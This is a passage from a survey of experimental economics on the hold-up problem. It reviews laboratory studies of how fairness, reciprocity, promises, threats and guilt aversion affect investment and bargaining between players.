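Merkel and Vanberg (2019), in *Legislative bargaining with joint production*, found a similar range in groups of three who had produced the surplus by completing a task. When all three had to agree, every proposal and agreement was a mixture of the equal and the proportional split. This pattern largely continued when a majority could decide, although Merkel and Vanberg had expected it to change because two members could then ignore the third's claims.

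People seem less attached to equal shares when they have produced the money themselves. Luhan and colleagues (2019) cite experiments by Cappelen and co-authors in which 50:50 splits were less common when the players had created the surplus than when the experimenter had provided it. Karagözoğlu's survey *Bargaining games with joint production* notes that fairness judgements also seem to depend on how bargaining power is distributed. If so, a proposer who can dictate terms may sincerely come to believe that a lower offer is fair, which would hurt an investor who relies on the proposer's conscience.

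### When a demand for fairness discourages investment

In the examples so far, a concern for fairness has helped the investor or at least done no harm. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* (*Theory and Decision*) describes a game in which this concern can hurt the investor. For example, an employer might not buy better equipment if the workers would then demand an equal share of the higher profits and strike if refused.

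In this game the investor also makes the offer, and the partner can only accept or refuse. The investor first chooses between two ultimatum games:

- In the first game, there are 200 tokens to divide, and the investor gets 40 tokens if the partner refuses the offer.
- In the second, there are 240 tokens to divide, but the investor gets nothing if the partner refuses.

Choosing the larger total counts as an investment because the investor gives up a safe outside option of 40 to add 40 to the surplus. If both players are selfish, the investment is worthwhile. The partner would accept the smallest possible offer, 20 tokens, so the investor would keep 220 after investing and 180 otherwise. The usual hold-up problem is absent because the investor has all the bargaining power.

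If the partner dislikes earning less than the investor, then by the same steps as before the partner refuses any offer below a fraction α/(1 + 2α) of the surplus, which is the total minus the investor's outside option. The surplus is 160 tokens without the investment and 240 with it. The investment adds only 40 to the total, but it also lowers the investor's outside option by 40, so the surplus the partner expects to share grows by 80.

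If the investor knew α exactly, investing would still be profitable in this game. With an α of 1, the investor could keep about 147 tokens without investing and 160 after investing. But an investor who doesn't know α can't be sure the partner will accept an offer. Suppose the investor offers 40% of the surplus and the partner accepts with probability p. The investor then expects 40 + 0.6p × 160 tokens from keeping the outside option and 0.6p × 240 from investing, so investing is better only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

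The experiment had 48 investors and 48 partners at a British university. Only 22 investors (46%) gave up the outside option to invest. About two months later, 41 of the 48 investors made the choice again, and 19 (46%) invested. Investors who kept the outside option often said they wanted to be sure of getting something if the partner refused.

Partners gave investors almost no credit for investing. Everyone had earlier played the same two games without the investor choosing between them, so the researchers could compare the lowest offers each partner would accept with and without that choice. In the game with 240 tokens, 35 of the 48 partners set the same minimum whether the investor had chosen the game or the experimenter had imposed it. Investors did not expect credit either, and they made much the same offers in both cases.

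Partners were probably not just acting out of self-interest when they ignored the investor's sacrifice, even though ignoring it let them ask for more. The researchers asked 42 other people, who had no money at stake in the division, which offers a partner ought to accept. Most of them also set the same minimum regardless of who had chosen the game. Only one gave the investor's choice as a reason to treat the investor differently, and that person wanted to punish investors who had kept the outside option. The partners looked at the division in front of them and did not think much about how the larger total had come about.

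This shows that a fair-minded partner can deter investment, but it is weak evidence that this happens often. The researchers chose a small return because a larger one might have inspired more gratitude. A typical offer was about 40% of the surplus, and the chance of acceptance was about 80%. At these rates, an investor would expect about 115 tokens after investing and 117 otherwise. The choice hardly affected expected earnings, so people choosing almost at random might also have invested about half the time. If giving up 40 tokens had added 120 to the total, as in a trust game that triples the money, the investor would have expected about 154 tokens at the same rates.

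Who makes the offer also matters. In the 60/100 game, fairness helps the investor because a fair-minded proposer voluntarily repays the cost. Here the fair-minded person can refuse the offer, and refusal hurts an investor who has given up the alternative.

### When the proposer does not know who would refuse

Partners' uncertainty about the investor can instead encourage investment. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information, Fairness, and the Hold-Up Problem* (von Siemens, 2009) presents a model in which all proposers are selfish, but some investors are fair-minded and refuse any offer below a certain share of the surplus. Only the investor knows his or her type.

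In the earlier example, where spending I creates 20√I, we can suppose that fair-minded investors refuse anything under 60% of the total. A proposer who knew that an investor was selfish would offer zero, so the investor would spend nothing. A proposer who knew that an investor was fair-minded would offer 60%, so the investor would spend 36, for a net gain of 36. Spending would still be well below the efficient 100.

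Suppose the proposer can't tell the two types apart and thinks there is a 70% chance that the investor is fair-minded. Offering 60% leaves the proposer with 40% of the total for certain. Offering nothing gives the proposer a 30% chance of keeping everything, because only a selfish investor would accept. The proposer therefore offers 60%, and selfish investors benefit from the proposer's uncertainty.

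A proposer's inference about the investor's type can support the efficient investment. Suppose selfish and fair-minded investors are both expected to spend 100, and a proposer who sees any other amount concludes that the investor is selfish. An investor who spends 100 receives 120 and gains 20, while one who spends 36 receives no acceptable offer and loses money. Even fair-minded investors, who would prefer to spend 36 if everyone knew their type, therefore spend 100 to avoid looking selfish.

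In this model, the sunk cost affects the offer only because the proposer uses it to guess what kind of person the investor is. It does not directly affect what anyone considers fair. This differs from Ellingsen and Johannesson's analysis of the 60/100 game, where investment requires many generous proposers.

The two models differ mainly because they represent refusal differently. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an investor who gets the lowest acceptable offer is still unhappy about being behind and is no better off than if they had refused, so an investor who expects only that offer has no reason to invest. In von Siemens's model, a fair-minded investor is fully satisfied once the offer reaches the threshold. The threshold can also be above half, which Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out for the 60/100 game.

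Von Siemens's result has one weakness: it depends on what proposers conclude from an investment they did not expect. In the example, similar beliefs could support any investment up to 144, including wastefully high amounts. Von Siemens shows that a stricter condition on these beliefs narrows the possibilities. Under that condition, fairness still increases investment if proposers think fair-minded investors are common enough, but investment is fully efficient only if investors must choose between separate amounts rather than any amount.

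He also cites a result by Ewerhart (2006) that depends on the bargaining procedure rather than on hidden types. If patient, inequity-averse players can alternate offers indefinitely and they count the investment cost when comparing payoffs, they divide the net surplus almost equally, which gives the investor nearly the right incentive to invest.

Experiments give limited support to the high thresholds in von Siemens's model. Without messages, both the Stockholm investors and responders in ordinary ultimatum games tended to accept offers near half the total. A proposer who has seen such offers accepted has little reason to fear that an investor will refuse 50, even though 50 does not cover a cost of 60.

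The mechanism is more plausible when the investment is small relative to what it creates. If paying 20 created 100, a threshold of 30 would give the investor a profit, and a selfish proposer would offer 30 if they expected more than 30% of investors to refuse less. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that about 40% of people would turn down an offer that low.

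## Repaying kindness and punishing exploitation

An investor who turns down 10 of the 100 kronor may dislike ending up so far behind, or may want to hit back at a proposer who could have offered 80. In the first case only the division matters, as in models of inequity aversion. In the second, the investor is responding to how the proposer behaved. Economists call this second motive reciprocity, a willingness to make sacrifices to reward kind acts or punish unkind ones.

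An experiment can separate reciprocity from concern for the division itself by giving people the same choice of outcomes twice, once after another player's decision has led to it and once with no such decision beforehand. Someone who cares only about the division should choose the same way both times. *Reciprocal Motives* describes an experiment designed to do this, which compares a small ultimatum game with two control games where one player alone decides the outcome.

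### Judging a choice by its alternatives

Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger published a formal theory of reciprocity in 2004, extending earlier work by Matthew Rabin. They measured a person's kindness by how far the amount they expect the other player to get is above or below the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given. Amounts above the midpoint are kind and amounts below it are unkind. People in the theory care about their own money, but they also like to help those who have been kind to them and hurt those who have been unkind. How strongly they react depends on their sensitivity to reciprocity, a number that varies from person to person.

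Suppose the proposer in the 60/100 game can offer only 80 or 10, and offers 10, expecting the investor to accept. The midpoint of the two possible offers is 45, so the offer is unkind by 35. Refusing costs the investor 10 kronor and takes 90 from the proposer. In the theory, the investor values this revenge at 35 × 90 times their sensitivity, so they refuse if their sensitivity is above 1/315.

If the proposer can offer only 10 or nothing, the midpoint is 5, so an offer of 10 is kind. The investor then accepts it, no matter how strong their sensitivity is. An inequity-averse investor would treat the two offers of 10 alike, because the money is the same.

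Repaying kindness follows the same logic, but the 60/100 game gives players less reason to do it than to take revenge. An investor who pays the 60 and expects an offer of 80 also expects the proposer to gain 20. Staying out would have left the proposer with nothing, so the investment is kind by only 10, the difference between 20 and the midpoint of 0 and 20. If the investor expects to get more back, the investment is less kind and the proposer has less reason to be grateful. Each krona added to the offer costs the proposer one krona and gives the investor one, so raising the offer is worthwhile only if the proposer's sensitivity is above 1/10. That is more than 30 times the sensitivity the investor needs to refuse the unkind offer. Revenge costs the investor little in this game, because giving up 10 kronor destroys 90 of the proposer's.

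### Who controls the result

Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) applied a version of the theory that includes only the punishment of unkindness in *Hold-up*, which was published in final form in 2013. They note that some experiments have found this motive to be stronger than the desire to repay kindness.

The opening example is an artist who agrees to paint a beautiful portrait for $5,000. The artist spends $2,000 worth of time on it, and the portrait is worth $8,000 to the buyer. The buyer then claims it is rather ugly and offers $1,000. The artist cannot enforce the original price because beauty is a matter of opinion. Nobody else would buy the portrait, but an angry artist can destroy it.

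Suppose a student hires a professor for private lessons on the same terms and offers $1,000 once the lessons are over. The professor can refuse the money but can't take back what the student has learned. The important difference from the artist's case is who controls the result of the investment. A plumber who has installed new pipes is in the artist's position if the law lets him remove them, and in the professor's if it does not.

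Battigalli (2020), in *Reciprocity*, sets out the payoffs in the laboratory version, which include a $2 fee for each player:

| Outcome | Investor | Proposer in the portrait game | Proposer in the lessons game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Investment, agreed price paid | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Investment, low price accepted | $1 | $9 | $9 |
| Investment, low price refused | $0 | $2 | $10 |

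In both games, a self-interested investor would accept the low price, so a self-interested proposer would offer it and nobody would invest. Refusing costs the investor $1 in both games, but it takes $7 from the proposer in the portrait game and gives the proposer an extra $1 in the lessons game. Vengeful investors therefore cannot protect themselves in the lessons game, and Dufwenberg and colleagues show that its only equilibrium is no investment.

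In the portrait game, a taste for revenge can prevent exploitation, but it can also sustain mistrust. Sufficiently vengeful players can reach an equilibrium in which the investor invests and the proposer pays the agreed price for fear of a refusal. They can also reach what the paper calls a "miserable" equilibrium, in which the proposer expects the investor to refuse, regards that as hostile, and offers the low price to hurt the investor first. The investor foresees this and does not invest.

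Sixty University of Arizona students took part, half in each game. They played five rounds with randomly chosen partners. Averaged over five sessions, investors in the portrait game invested 76% of the time, compared with 40% in the lessons game. Proposers who had the chance to exploit an investor did so 70% of the time in the portrait game and 91% in the lessons game. Investors then refused the low price 40% of the time in the portrait game and never in the lessons game. All three differences are statistically significant, even though five sessions is a small sample. The session figures show a smaller drop in exploitation than the fall from 100% to 50% that Yang describes.

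Exploitation remained common because it was still profitable. At a refusal rate of 40%, a proposer who offered the low price in the portrait game earned about $6.20 on average, compared with $5 for paying the agreed price. Investors would have had to refuse more than 57% of low offers to make exploitation unprofitable. Investors roughly broke even in the portrait game and lost about 60 cents in the lessons game.

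The experiment is good evidence that control matters, but it doesn't show that investors were reacting to the proposer's intentions. In Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, an investor in the portrait game would refuse the low price if α were above 1/6, because refusing narrows the gap between the players from $8 to $2. In the lessons game refusing widens the gap to $10, so no investor would refuse. The model therefore also predicts more refusals in the portrait game, although it predicts too many, since Fehr and Schmidt estimate that 70% of people have an α above 1/6.

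The ability to punish may also have little effect by itself. In *Deterring Exploitation*, Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2026) studied a game without investment in which one player can take another's money. When victims could destroy the taker's money at no cost, they punished much more, but takers took just as much as before. Takers took less only when they could also give money to the other player, and the average share taken then fell from 60% to below 40%. This fits the idea that people judge a choice against its alternatives, since taking looks worse when giving was possible, but the result could also reflect a change in what people thought was normal.

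### A fine left unused and a power to refuse

Fehr and List, who compared students with Costa Rican chief executives in 2004, also ran a trust game in which the investor named the amount they wanted back and could attach a fixed fine for returning less. Yang reports that recipients returned more when investors could set a fine, and returned the most when investors could have set one but chose not to.

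A more natural explanation for this than deterrence, which is Yang's reading, is that recipients saw the absence of a fine as a sign of trust and repaid it. A fine can't deter anyone once the investor has decided not to attach it. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's terms, an investor who gives up a way of hurting the other player is kinder than one who never had it. Some of the difference may come from the investors, since those who left out the fine may also have sent more money or asked for less.

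Zheng and co-authors (2020) tried to separate the effect of reciprocity from that of being able to refuse. The 60/100 game combines the two, because a proposer may make a good offer out of gratitude or fear of refusal. Participants first played either a trust game, where the investor cannot refuse, or an ultimatum game, where refusal is possible but nobody has invested. They then played a full hold-up game. Before deciding whether to invest, each investor learned what their new partner had done in the earlier game.

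Yang reports that Zheng and co-authors found strong evidence for reciprocity but not enough for the power to refuse. Investors underinvested less when they knew how their partner had behaved in the trust game. This makes sense because a recipient who returns money without having to has shown some decency, while a generous ultimatum offer may only show caution.

The result does not contradict those of the portrait and lessons games, because Dufwenberg and colleagues changed how much damage a refusal would do, while Zheng and co-authors changed what investors knew about their partners. Also, failing to detect an effect of the power to refuse is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

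### When expectations are disappointed

An investor's anger may depend more on what they were hoping for than on what the other player could have done. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Promises and Punishment*, tested this idea with a model in which frustration is the gap between the payoff a person expected at the start and the best payoff still available. In the model, a frustrated person is willing to give up money to hurt the other player, and this willingness grows with the gap.

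In their game, both players start with $5. If the investor puts in the full $5, the total doubles to $20, and the proposer decides whether to share or take. In one version, sharing gives the investor $13 and the proposer $7, while taking leaves the investor with $3 and the proposer with $17. If the proposer takes, the investor can either accept the $3 or refuse it and leave both players with nothing.

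When the proposer takes, an investor who was certain of getting $13 feels $10 of frustration, while one who had planned to stay out and keep $5 feels only $2. Refusing costs the investor $3 and the proposer $17, so the confident investor refuses if their sensitivity to anger is above 3/(10 × 17), or about 0.02. The pessimistic investor needs a sensitivity above 3/(2 × 17), or about 0.09. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.05 would therefore refuse after high hopes and accept after low ones, although the payoffs are the same. In this model, a promise to share can protect an investment because it raises the investor's hopes, which makes betrayal riskier for the proposer.

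Two hundred people at Virginia Tech played 20 rounds of the game and were randomly re-paired before each one. If the proposer took, the investor received between $1 and $5. If the proposer shared, the investor received either $4 or $10 more. In ten of the rounds, proposers could send investors a message beforehand. Investors stated how likely they thought the proposer was to share, and how likely they were to stay out or to refuse. In the rounds with messages, they answered both before and after reading them. The researchers paid a flat $5 for these answers because paying for accuracy could have tempted players to make their predictions come true.

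Investors put in their money 77% of the time. Proposers then shared in 69% of cases. When they did not, investors refused 38% of the time. Investors refused less often when accepting was worth more, from at least 75% of cases at $1 to no more than 17% at $5. In the statistical analysis, each extra dollar lowered the chance of refusal by about 18 percentage points.

The main test was whether investors who had expected sharing more strongly refused more often after a disappointment. They did. An investor who thought sharing was 10 percentage points more likely was about 2.5 points more likely to refuse. But this link was no longer statistically significant once Dufwenberg and colleagues allowed for differences between people or between sessions. It may therefore arise because people who expect fairness also tend to punish its absence. Investors made fewer than five such decisions each on average,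 which was too few to tell.

The investors' stated plans give firmer evidence, because every investor stated a plan in every round. When the same investor thought sharing was 10 points more likely, their stated chance of refusing rose by about 1.2 points. This effect is small, and investors may not have acted on their plans.

Messages had larger effects. The median investor put the chance of sharing at 55% in rounds without messages and 70% in rounds with them, and the median stated chance of refusing rose from 10% to 20%. Across all rounds, sharing occurred in 47% of those without messages and 60% of those with them. Messages seemed to have a lasting influence, since players who had them in the first half kept sharing at a high rate after the messages stopped. In the first ten rounds alone, the sharing rate was 35% without messages and 59% with them.

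Promises accounted for the change in beliefs. About a third of messages contained a promise to share, and the other messages barely changed investors' expectations. After a promise, proposers who received an investment shared 95% of the time, compared with 63% otherwise. Investors refused after 10 of the 15 broken promises, or 67%, compared with 38% when a proposer took the money without having promised anything. This difference is in the predicted direction, but 15 cases are very few. Proposers also chose whether to promise, and those who meant to share may have been more willing to promise.

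Inequity aversion alone cannot easily explain the results. Under that theory, an investor who refuses one offer should never accept a lower one. But 36 of the 100 investors broke this rule or gave different answers to the same offer at different times. Of the rest, 28 followed the rule, 33 accepted every offer, and three saw too few offers to classify. Some of the 36 may have made mistakes or changed their minds, and investors who faced more offers had more chances to be inconsistent.

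The beliefs also suggest that the mutual hostility of the miserable equilibrium was uncommon in the portrait game. If it were common, investors who expected little sharing would have planned both to stay out and to refuse. They did plan to stay out, but they were less likely than optimistic investors to plan a refusal, and they seemed resigned to being exploited.

The link between hopes and planned refusals was statistically significant for men but not for women. However, the two estimates are too imprecise to show that men and women differ. The researchers had not set out to look for this difference, though an earlier experiment had found something similar.

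### What the other player has to see

Partners can't repay an investment they don't know about. This is the usual explanation for Hackett's finding that people invested more when their partners could see how much they had invested. In the 2007 experiment by Sloof and colleagues, partners who saw that the investor had not invested always demanded everything. When they saw an investment, they left the investor enough to cover its cost.

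Even so, hiding the investment helped in that experiment when the cost was high. Yang writes that the benefit of visibility in Hackett's experiments was also larger when costs were high, and calls this consistent with Sloof and colleagues. The two results seem to conflict. But the experiments differ in many ways, including whether one player or both invested, so cost may not explain the contrast.

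Partners also consider why the investor acted. In Morita and Servátka's 2018 experiment, a larger outside option made partners less generous to investors who had paid to improve it and more generous to those who had not. Reciprocity explains both effects. An investor who passes up a chance to strengthen their own position does the partner a favour, and the more valuable the chance, the greater the favour. Spending money to gain leverage looks opportunistic, especially when the leverage is large.

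However, people do not always give credit for such restraint. Partners in the British experiment mostly ignored the 40 tokens that investors had given up to enlarge the total. This may be because the sacrifice also served the investors' own interests, whereas the investors in Morita and Servátka's experiment had turned down an advantage.

### Teammates and track records

In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Morita and Servátka randomly divided participants into two teams. The teams wore uniforms and worked on trivia questions to strengthen their sense of belonging. Each person then played a hold-up game once, with either a teammate or a member of the other team. When the two players were teammates, investors invested more often and partners gave more back.

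Morita and Servátka explain this as greater altruism within a group. Unlike reciprocity, this altruism does not depend on what the other person has done. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from warmth towards teammates and how much from coolness towards the other team. Still, the teams had been formed at random an hour earlier and had no shared history or future, so even a very weak connection was enough to change behaviour.

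Knowing how people behaved in the past can have a similar effect. In one version of their 1995 trust game, Berg and colleagues gave players a summary of what earlier participants had sent and returned. Yang reports that recipients who saw the summary returned higher amounts more often. The summary contained no information about a player's own partner, so it could only change what players thought was normal or likely to be profitable.

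Information about a particular partner is more useful. Charness and co-authors (2011) told investors how their partner had behaved in earlier rounds, either as a recipient or as an investor. Both kinds of information increased investment by a similar amount, but partners became more trustworthy only when investors would learn how they had behaved as recipients. Investors were apparently willing to trust people who had trusted others, even though those people had no extra incentive to repay them. This pattern is known as indirect reciprocity.

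In experiments where participants have a reputation to protect, unlike in a single round between strangers, a rise in trustworthiness shows only that exploiting others now has worse consequences for the exploiter, not that people have become kinder.

A track record may not be enough to produce efficient investment. Huck and co-authors (2012) found that investors invested more when they could identify partners and learn how they had behaved, but still less than the efficient amount. Showing them every past decision by every partner did not increase investment further. Investment became efficient only when partners also had to compete for investors, so that a partner with a bad record could lose business to one with a better record.

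Past conduct is harder to judge when the investor can't tell whether a low price is fair. Haruvy and co-authors (2019) studied a game in which product quality depended partly on luck and only the buyer could see it. A buyer might offer a low price because the product was poor, or falsely claim that it was poor to save money. Over 100 rounds with changing partners, sellers still invested more when they had information about the buyer's reputation.

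## Promises and threats before the investment

Strangers who meet only once have no track record, but they can still talk. In theory, talking should make no difference to a hold-up game between selfish players, because their messages would be cheap talk, which is free and not binding.

Ellingsen and Johannesson tested this with two further versions of the 60/100 game. In one, the proposer sent the investor a written message before the investor decided whether to pay the 60 kronor. In the other, the investor sent a message with the investment decision, so the proposer read it before making an offer. Players could write anything they liked, without suggestions from the experimenters. Most saw that a proposer would want to make a promise and an investor a threat.

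| | No messages | Investor writes | Proposer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Investment rate | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Mean offer | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
| Investor's mean profit | −12.86 | −6.43 | +8.75 |
| Share of the possible net surplus achieved | 16% | 33% | 45% |

Both kinds of message seem to have helped, but not all of the differences are statistically significant. Compared with the silent version, investment rose significantly when the investor could write (p = 0.015), but the rise when the proposer could write may be due to chance (p = 0.125). Offers rose significantly when the proposer could write (p = 0.017) but not when the investor could (p = 0.125). Investors earned significantly more when the proposer wrote than in the silent version (p = 0.033) or when they wrote themselves (p = 0.048).

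The offers and profits come from only 14, 21 and 16 investments, and with nine comparisons in all, a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence. Conditions also differed slightly, since players in the silent version received a participation fee of 100 kronor, while those who could send messages received 60 and took part during seminar time. Ellingsen and Johannesson are therefore more confident comparing the two message versions with each other than comparing either with the silent version.

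### Kept promises and abandoned threats

Of the 30 proposers who could write a message, 12 promised an offer of 80 kronor and five promised 70. Investors paid the 60 kronor after ten of these 17 promises, and all ten proposers kept their word. Another six investors paid after a message that promised nothing definite. The proposers who sent those six messages offered an average of at most 58 kronor, compared with an average of at least 77 from the ten who had kept their promises.

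Investors were more sceptical of promises than the results justified. They invested after 59% of the promises, only slightly more often than the 46% for other messages, even though all ten investors who relied on a promise made a profit of at least 10 kronor. But ten promises are too few to show that proposers almost never lie. If proposers broke one promise in four, all ten would still be kept about 6% of the time.

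Threats were much less reliable. Of the 21 investors who paid and could send a message, 16 suggested an offer of 80, and nine of the 21 said they would refuse anything below the amount they had named. Four of these nine were then offered at least that amount. The other five were offered less, and four of them accepted anyway, including one who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 and then accepted 30. The fifth carried out the threat and turned down an offer of 50.

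Investors' messages may have changed the offers. Very low offers became rarer, and the most common offers were 60 and 80, each made six times. Ellingsen and Johannesson note that 60 was close to the best offer for a selfish proposer, given how often investors refused. Three investors refused offers of 20, 60 and 75, though none had explicitly threatened to refuse such an offer. Ellingsen and Johannesson suspect that the investor who refused 75 may have misunderstood the offer.

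Promises may also have looked more credible than threats because people can tell when a message is insincere. Investors would then not invest after false promises, and proposers would defy only empty threats, so the experiment would show many kept promises and many abandoned threats even if people were equally sincere about both. But the promises that attracted investment read much like those that didn't, and Ellingsen and Johannesson doubt that people can detect a lie in a short note from a stranger. They acknowledge that settling the question would require a different experiment.

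### A cost of breaking one's word

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the contrast by adding a personal cost, k, to the model of inequity aversion. A player incurs this cost when they don't do what they said they would. If players were otherwise selfish, the cost would make promises and threats equally credible. With a k of 30, a proposer could credibly promise up to 30 kronor, and an investor could credibly threaten to refuse anything less than 30.

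Inequity aversion makes promises and threats differ. Suppose an investor has threatened to refuse anything under 80 and is offered 60. By accepting, the investor breaks even but ends up 40 behind the proposer, whereas by refusing, the investor loses 60 and ends up 60 behind. Carrying out the threat therefore loses the investor 60 kronor and adds a disutility of 20α from the wider gap, so the investor will do it only if k is greater than 60 + 20α.

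The proposer's dislike of being ahead has the opposite effect. As in the silent game, a proposer with a β above 1/2 prefers to offer 80 anyway, and so loses nothing by keeping a promise to do so. A proposer with a lower β is tempted to offer less, but each krona held back is worth only 1 − 2β to them because it also widens their lead over the investor. If 33.3 is the lowest offer the investor would accept, the proposer gains 46.7 × (1 − 2β) by offering that instead of a promised 80.

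The table shows how large k must be in each case, using the values of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt estimated.

| Investor's α | k needed to refuse 60 after a threat | Proposer's β | k needed to keep a promise of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 0.25 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 140 | | |

Fair-mindedness makes some threats easier to carry out and others harder. At an offer of 40, refusing narrows the gap between the players from 80 to 60, so an investor who dislikes being behind finds it easier to refuse. Above 50, refusing widens the gap. An investor needs more than 60 to make a profit, so a fair-minded investor finds it hardest to carry out the threats that would protect the investment.

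Threats remain weaker than promises when players do not know how much the other dislikes inequality. Suppose that all proposers are selfish and investors have the values of α in the table, in the proportions Fehr and Schmidt estimated. A proposer who breaks a promise of 80 again does best by offering 33.3. This earns the proposer 60 on average, compared with 20 for keeping the promise, so the promise is credible if k is at least 40. With threats, no one invests unless k is at least 60.

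The rise in offers when proposers could write implies a cost k of about 24 kronor, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 44. If everyone had a cost of 24, a selfish proposer would still break a promise of 80. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, proposers should therefore have broken about three of the ten promises, but they broke none. A cost of 24 also cannot explain why some investors refused 60 or 75. The cost probably varies between people, or proposers who knew they would break a promise may have avoided making one.

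Ellingsen and Johannesson call their analysis quite speculative. They do not know whether k is fixed or grows with the money at stake. They also point out that the contrast between promises and threats may depend on who is speaking. In their game, the player in the stronger position makes the promise and the player in the weaker position makes the threat. These positions are reversed when a hostage promises not to go to the police and a kidnapper threatens violence, and the same model might then favour the threat.

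### Messages when both players make demands

A promise has a simpler role in a Nash demand game, where both players state their demands at once. Suppose the proposer writes, "I will ask for 20." If the investor believes this and asks for 80, the proposer has a selfish reason to keep the promise, because asking for more would ruin the deal. In the ultimatum version, by contrast, a proposer who has promised the investor 80 can gain by offering less.

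Ellingsen and Johannesson studied this version in the laboratory in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004). Without messages, investment was low and players often failed to make compatible demands. Letting one player send a message helped pairs coordinate, though some still failed. Pairs that succeeded usually agreed on a division that looked fair.

Investors did at least as well when the proposer sent the message as when they sent it themselves. This is surprising because the sender could use the message to claim most of the surplus. An investor could announce a demand of 95, and a selfish proposer who believed it would ask for 5. Players seem to have used messages mainly to confirm that both would follow the fair division. It may not matter much who sends the message for that purpose, and a message from the proposer has the advantage of telling the investor what demand to expect.

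The two experiments therefore show different benefits of talking. Messages in the demand game can help even completely selfish players, because they need to know which division to expect. In the ultimatum version, selfish players who know each other to be selfish gain nothing from messages, so proposers who keep their promises must have some reason other than money.

### Guilt about disappointing someone

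One possible reason is guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than one thinks they expected. In the 60/100 game, suppose the proposer believes the investor expects an offer of E. If the proposer offers s, which is no more than E, the proposer's satisfaction is:

(100 − s) − g(E − s)

Here g measures how sensitive the proposer is to guilt. Each krona added to the offer costs the proposer one krona and removes g units of guilt. If investors accept any offer, a proposer with g above 1 offers E, and one with g below 1 offers nothing, whatever the investor expects.

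In this theory, a promise works by changing E. For example, a proposer might think the investor expects 65 without a promise and 80 after one. If the proposer's g is 1.2, the promise raises the offer from 65 to 80. The investor can foresee this and so has a reason to believe the promise, and that belief gives the proposer a reason to keep it.

In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model, breaking a promise has a cost k that does not depend on what anyone expects. The two theories' predictions differ most clearly for a promise that nobody believes. Breaking it causes little guilt, because there is no expectation to disappoint, but the person who breaks it still bears the cost k.

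The best-known experiment on guilt aversion is in Charness and Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006). One player decides whether to trust a partner. If the first player does, the partner either keeps the money or rolls a die, and the first player is paid unless it shows a one. The partner can easily let the first player down without being caught, because a first player who gets nothing can't tell whether the partner was selfish or the roll was unlucky.

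In some sessions, the partner could first send a message. Charness and Dufwenberg also asked players what they expected their partner to do, and asked partners to guess the answers. Promises increased trustworthy behaviour, and partners who thought the other player expected more of them were more likely to roll. Both results are consistent with guilt aversion.

The partners seem to have acted from internal motives rather than to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repetition of the experiment, designed to remove this concern. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

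A more serious objection is that beliefs and behaviour are only correlated. Someone who rolls the die because they value honesty may assume that the other player expects honesty. High expectations would then accompany trustworthy behaviour without causing it.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, tried to separate the explanations by varying the form of the promise. Partners could only choose whether to send a ready-made promise, not write their own. If people simply disliked breaking their word, these promises should have worked as well as handwritten ones, but players behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. This mainly favours guilt aversion, since a standard promise may do little to raise expectations. However, people may also not feel that they have given their word when they choose a ready-made sentence.

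### Switching the person who received the promise

A promise normally raises someone's expectations and also commits the person who makes it. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these effects by switching partners after the promise.

Pairs of players exchanged several messages before they knew which of them would decide how to divide the money. Many promised to share if they were chosen. Once the experimenter had picked the decider, there was a 50% chance that the other player would be replaced by someone from another pair. Only the decider knew about the switch, and they could read the messages that the new partner had received earlier.

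Suppose Anna promises Ben that she will share, and Carla gets the same promise from David. Anna is then chosen to decide whether to share, and Carla takes Ben's place. Carla doesn't know about the switch and expects as much as Ben did, but Anna has promised her nothing. If Anna shares because she would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations, she should share with Carla as readily as with Ben. If she cares only about keeping her own word, she should be less generous to Carla.

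Vanberg found that players were less likely to share with a new partner, even one who had received a promise from someone else. Such a promise made no significant difference to sharing, although the players deciding knew that it raised the new partner's expectations. He concluded that changes in expectations cannot explain the effect of promises, and that people value keeping their word for its own sake.

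This rules out expectations as the whole explanation in that game, but people may still care about expectations they have created themselves. Stone and Stremitzer (2020), in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*, point out that Vanberg varied expectations only for new partners, to whom the decision-maker had promised nothing. They raise the same problem with a 2010 study by Ellingsen and co-authors, in which nobody had made a promise. Players in that study learned what their partners expected, with no significant effect on their generosity.

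In *Promises and Expectations* (2013, final version 2017), Ederer and Stremitzer tested the missing case by using an unreliable random device to vary what the recipient of a promise could expect for reasons unrelated to the person who made it. Stone and Stremitzer report that people were more likely to keep their own promises when the recipient expected more. An aversion to lying that is equally strong for every broken promise cannot explain this. The result also fits Vanberg's if expectations matter only, or mainly, to the person who raised them.

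Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg, Papa and Passarelli (2019) stayed closer to Vanberg's game but set the chance of a partner switch at either 25% or 75%. People who receive a promise should have more confidence in it when a switch is unlikely, so this also varied expectations. The results again supported a preference for keeping one's word and did not support guilt aversion.

### The same test with one-way promises

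Besides switching partners, Vanberg changed how players communicated. Charness and Dufwenberg's players had fixed roles, and only one of them could write. Vanberg's players exchanged messages before learning their roles, so they could in effect agree that whoever was chosen would share. Breaking such an agreement may feel worse than breaking a promise made in a single note.

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) combined the switching procedure with Charness and Dufwenberg's original game. In Rome, 226 students played ten rounds, each with a different partner. The partner could send one message of up to 90 characters before the first player decided whether to trust them. About 47% of messages contained a promise. First players trusted the partner 76% of the time after a promise and 49% after other messages.

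Half of the first players who had chosen to trust then moved to a new partner, who knew about the switch and could read the message the first player had received. The table shows how often partners rolled the die instead of keeping the money.

| | Same player as before | New player who had received a promise | New player who had received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner had made a promise | 74% | 70% | 59% |
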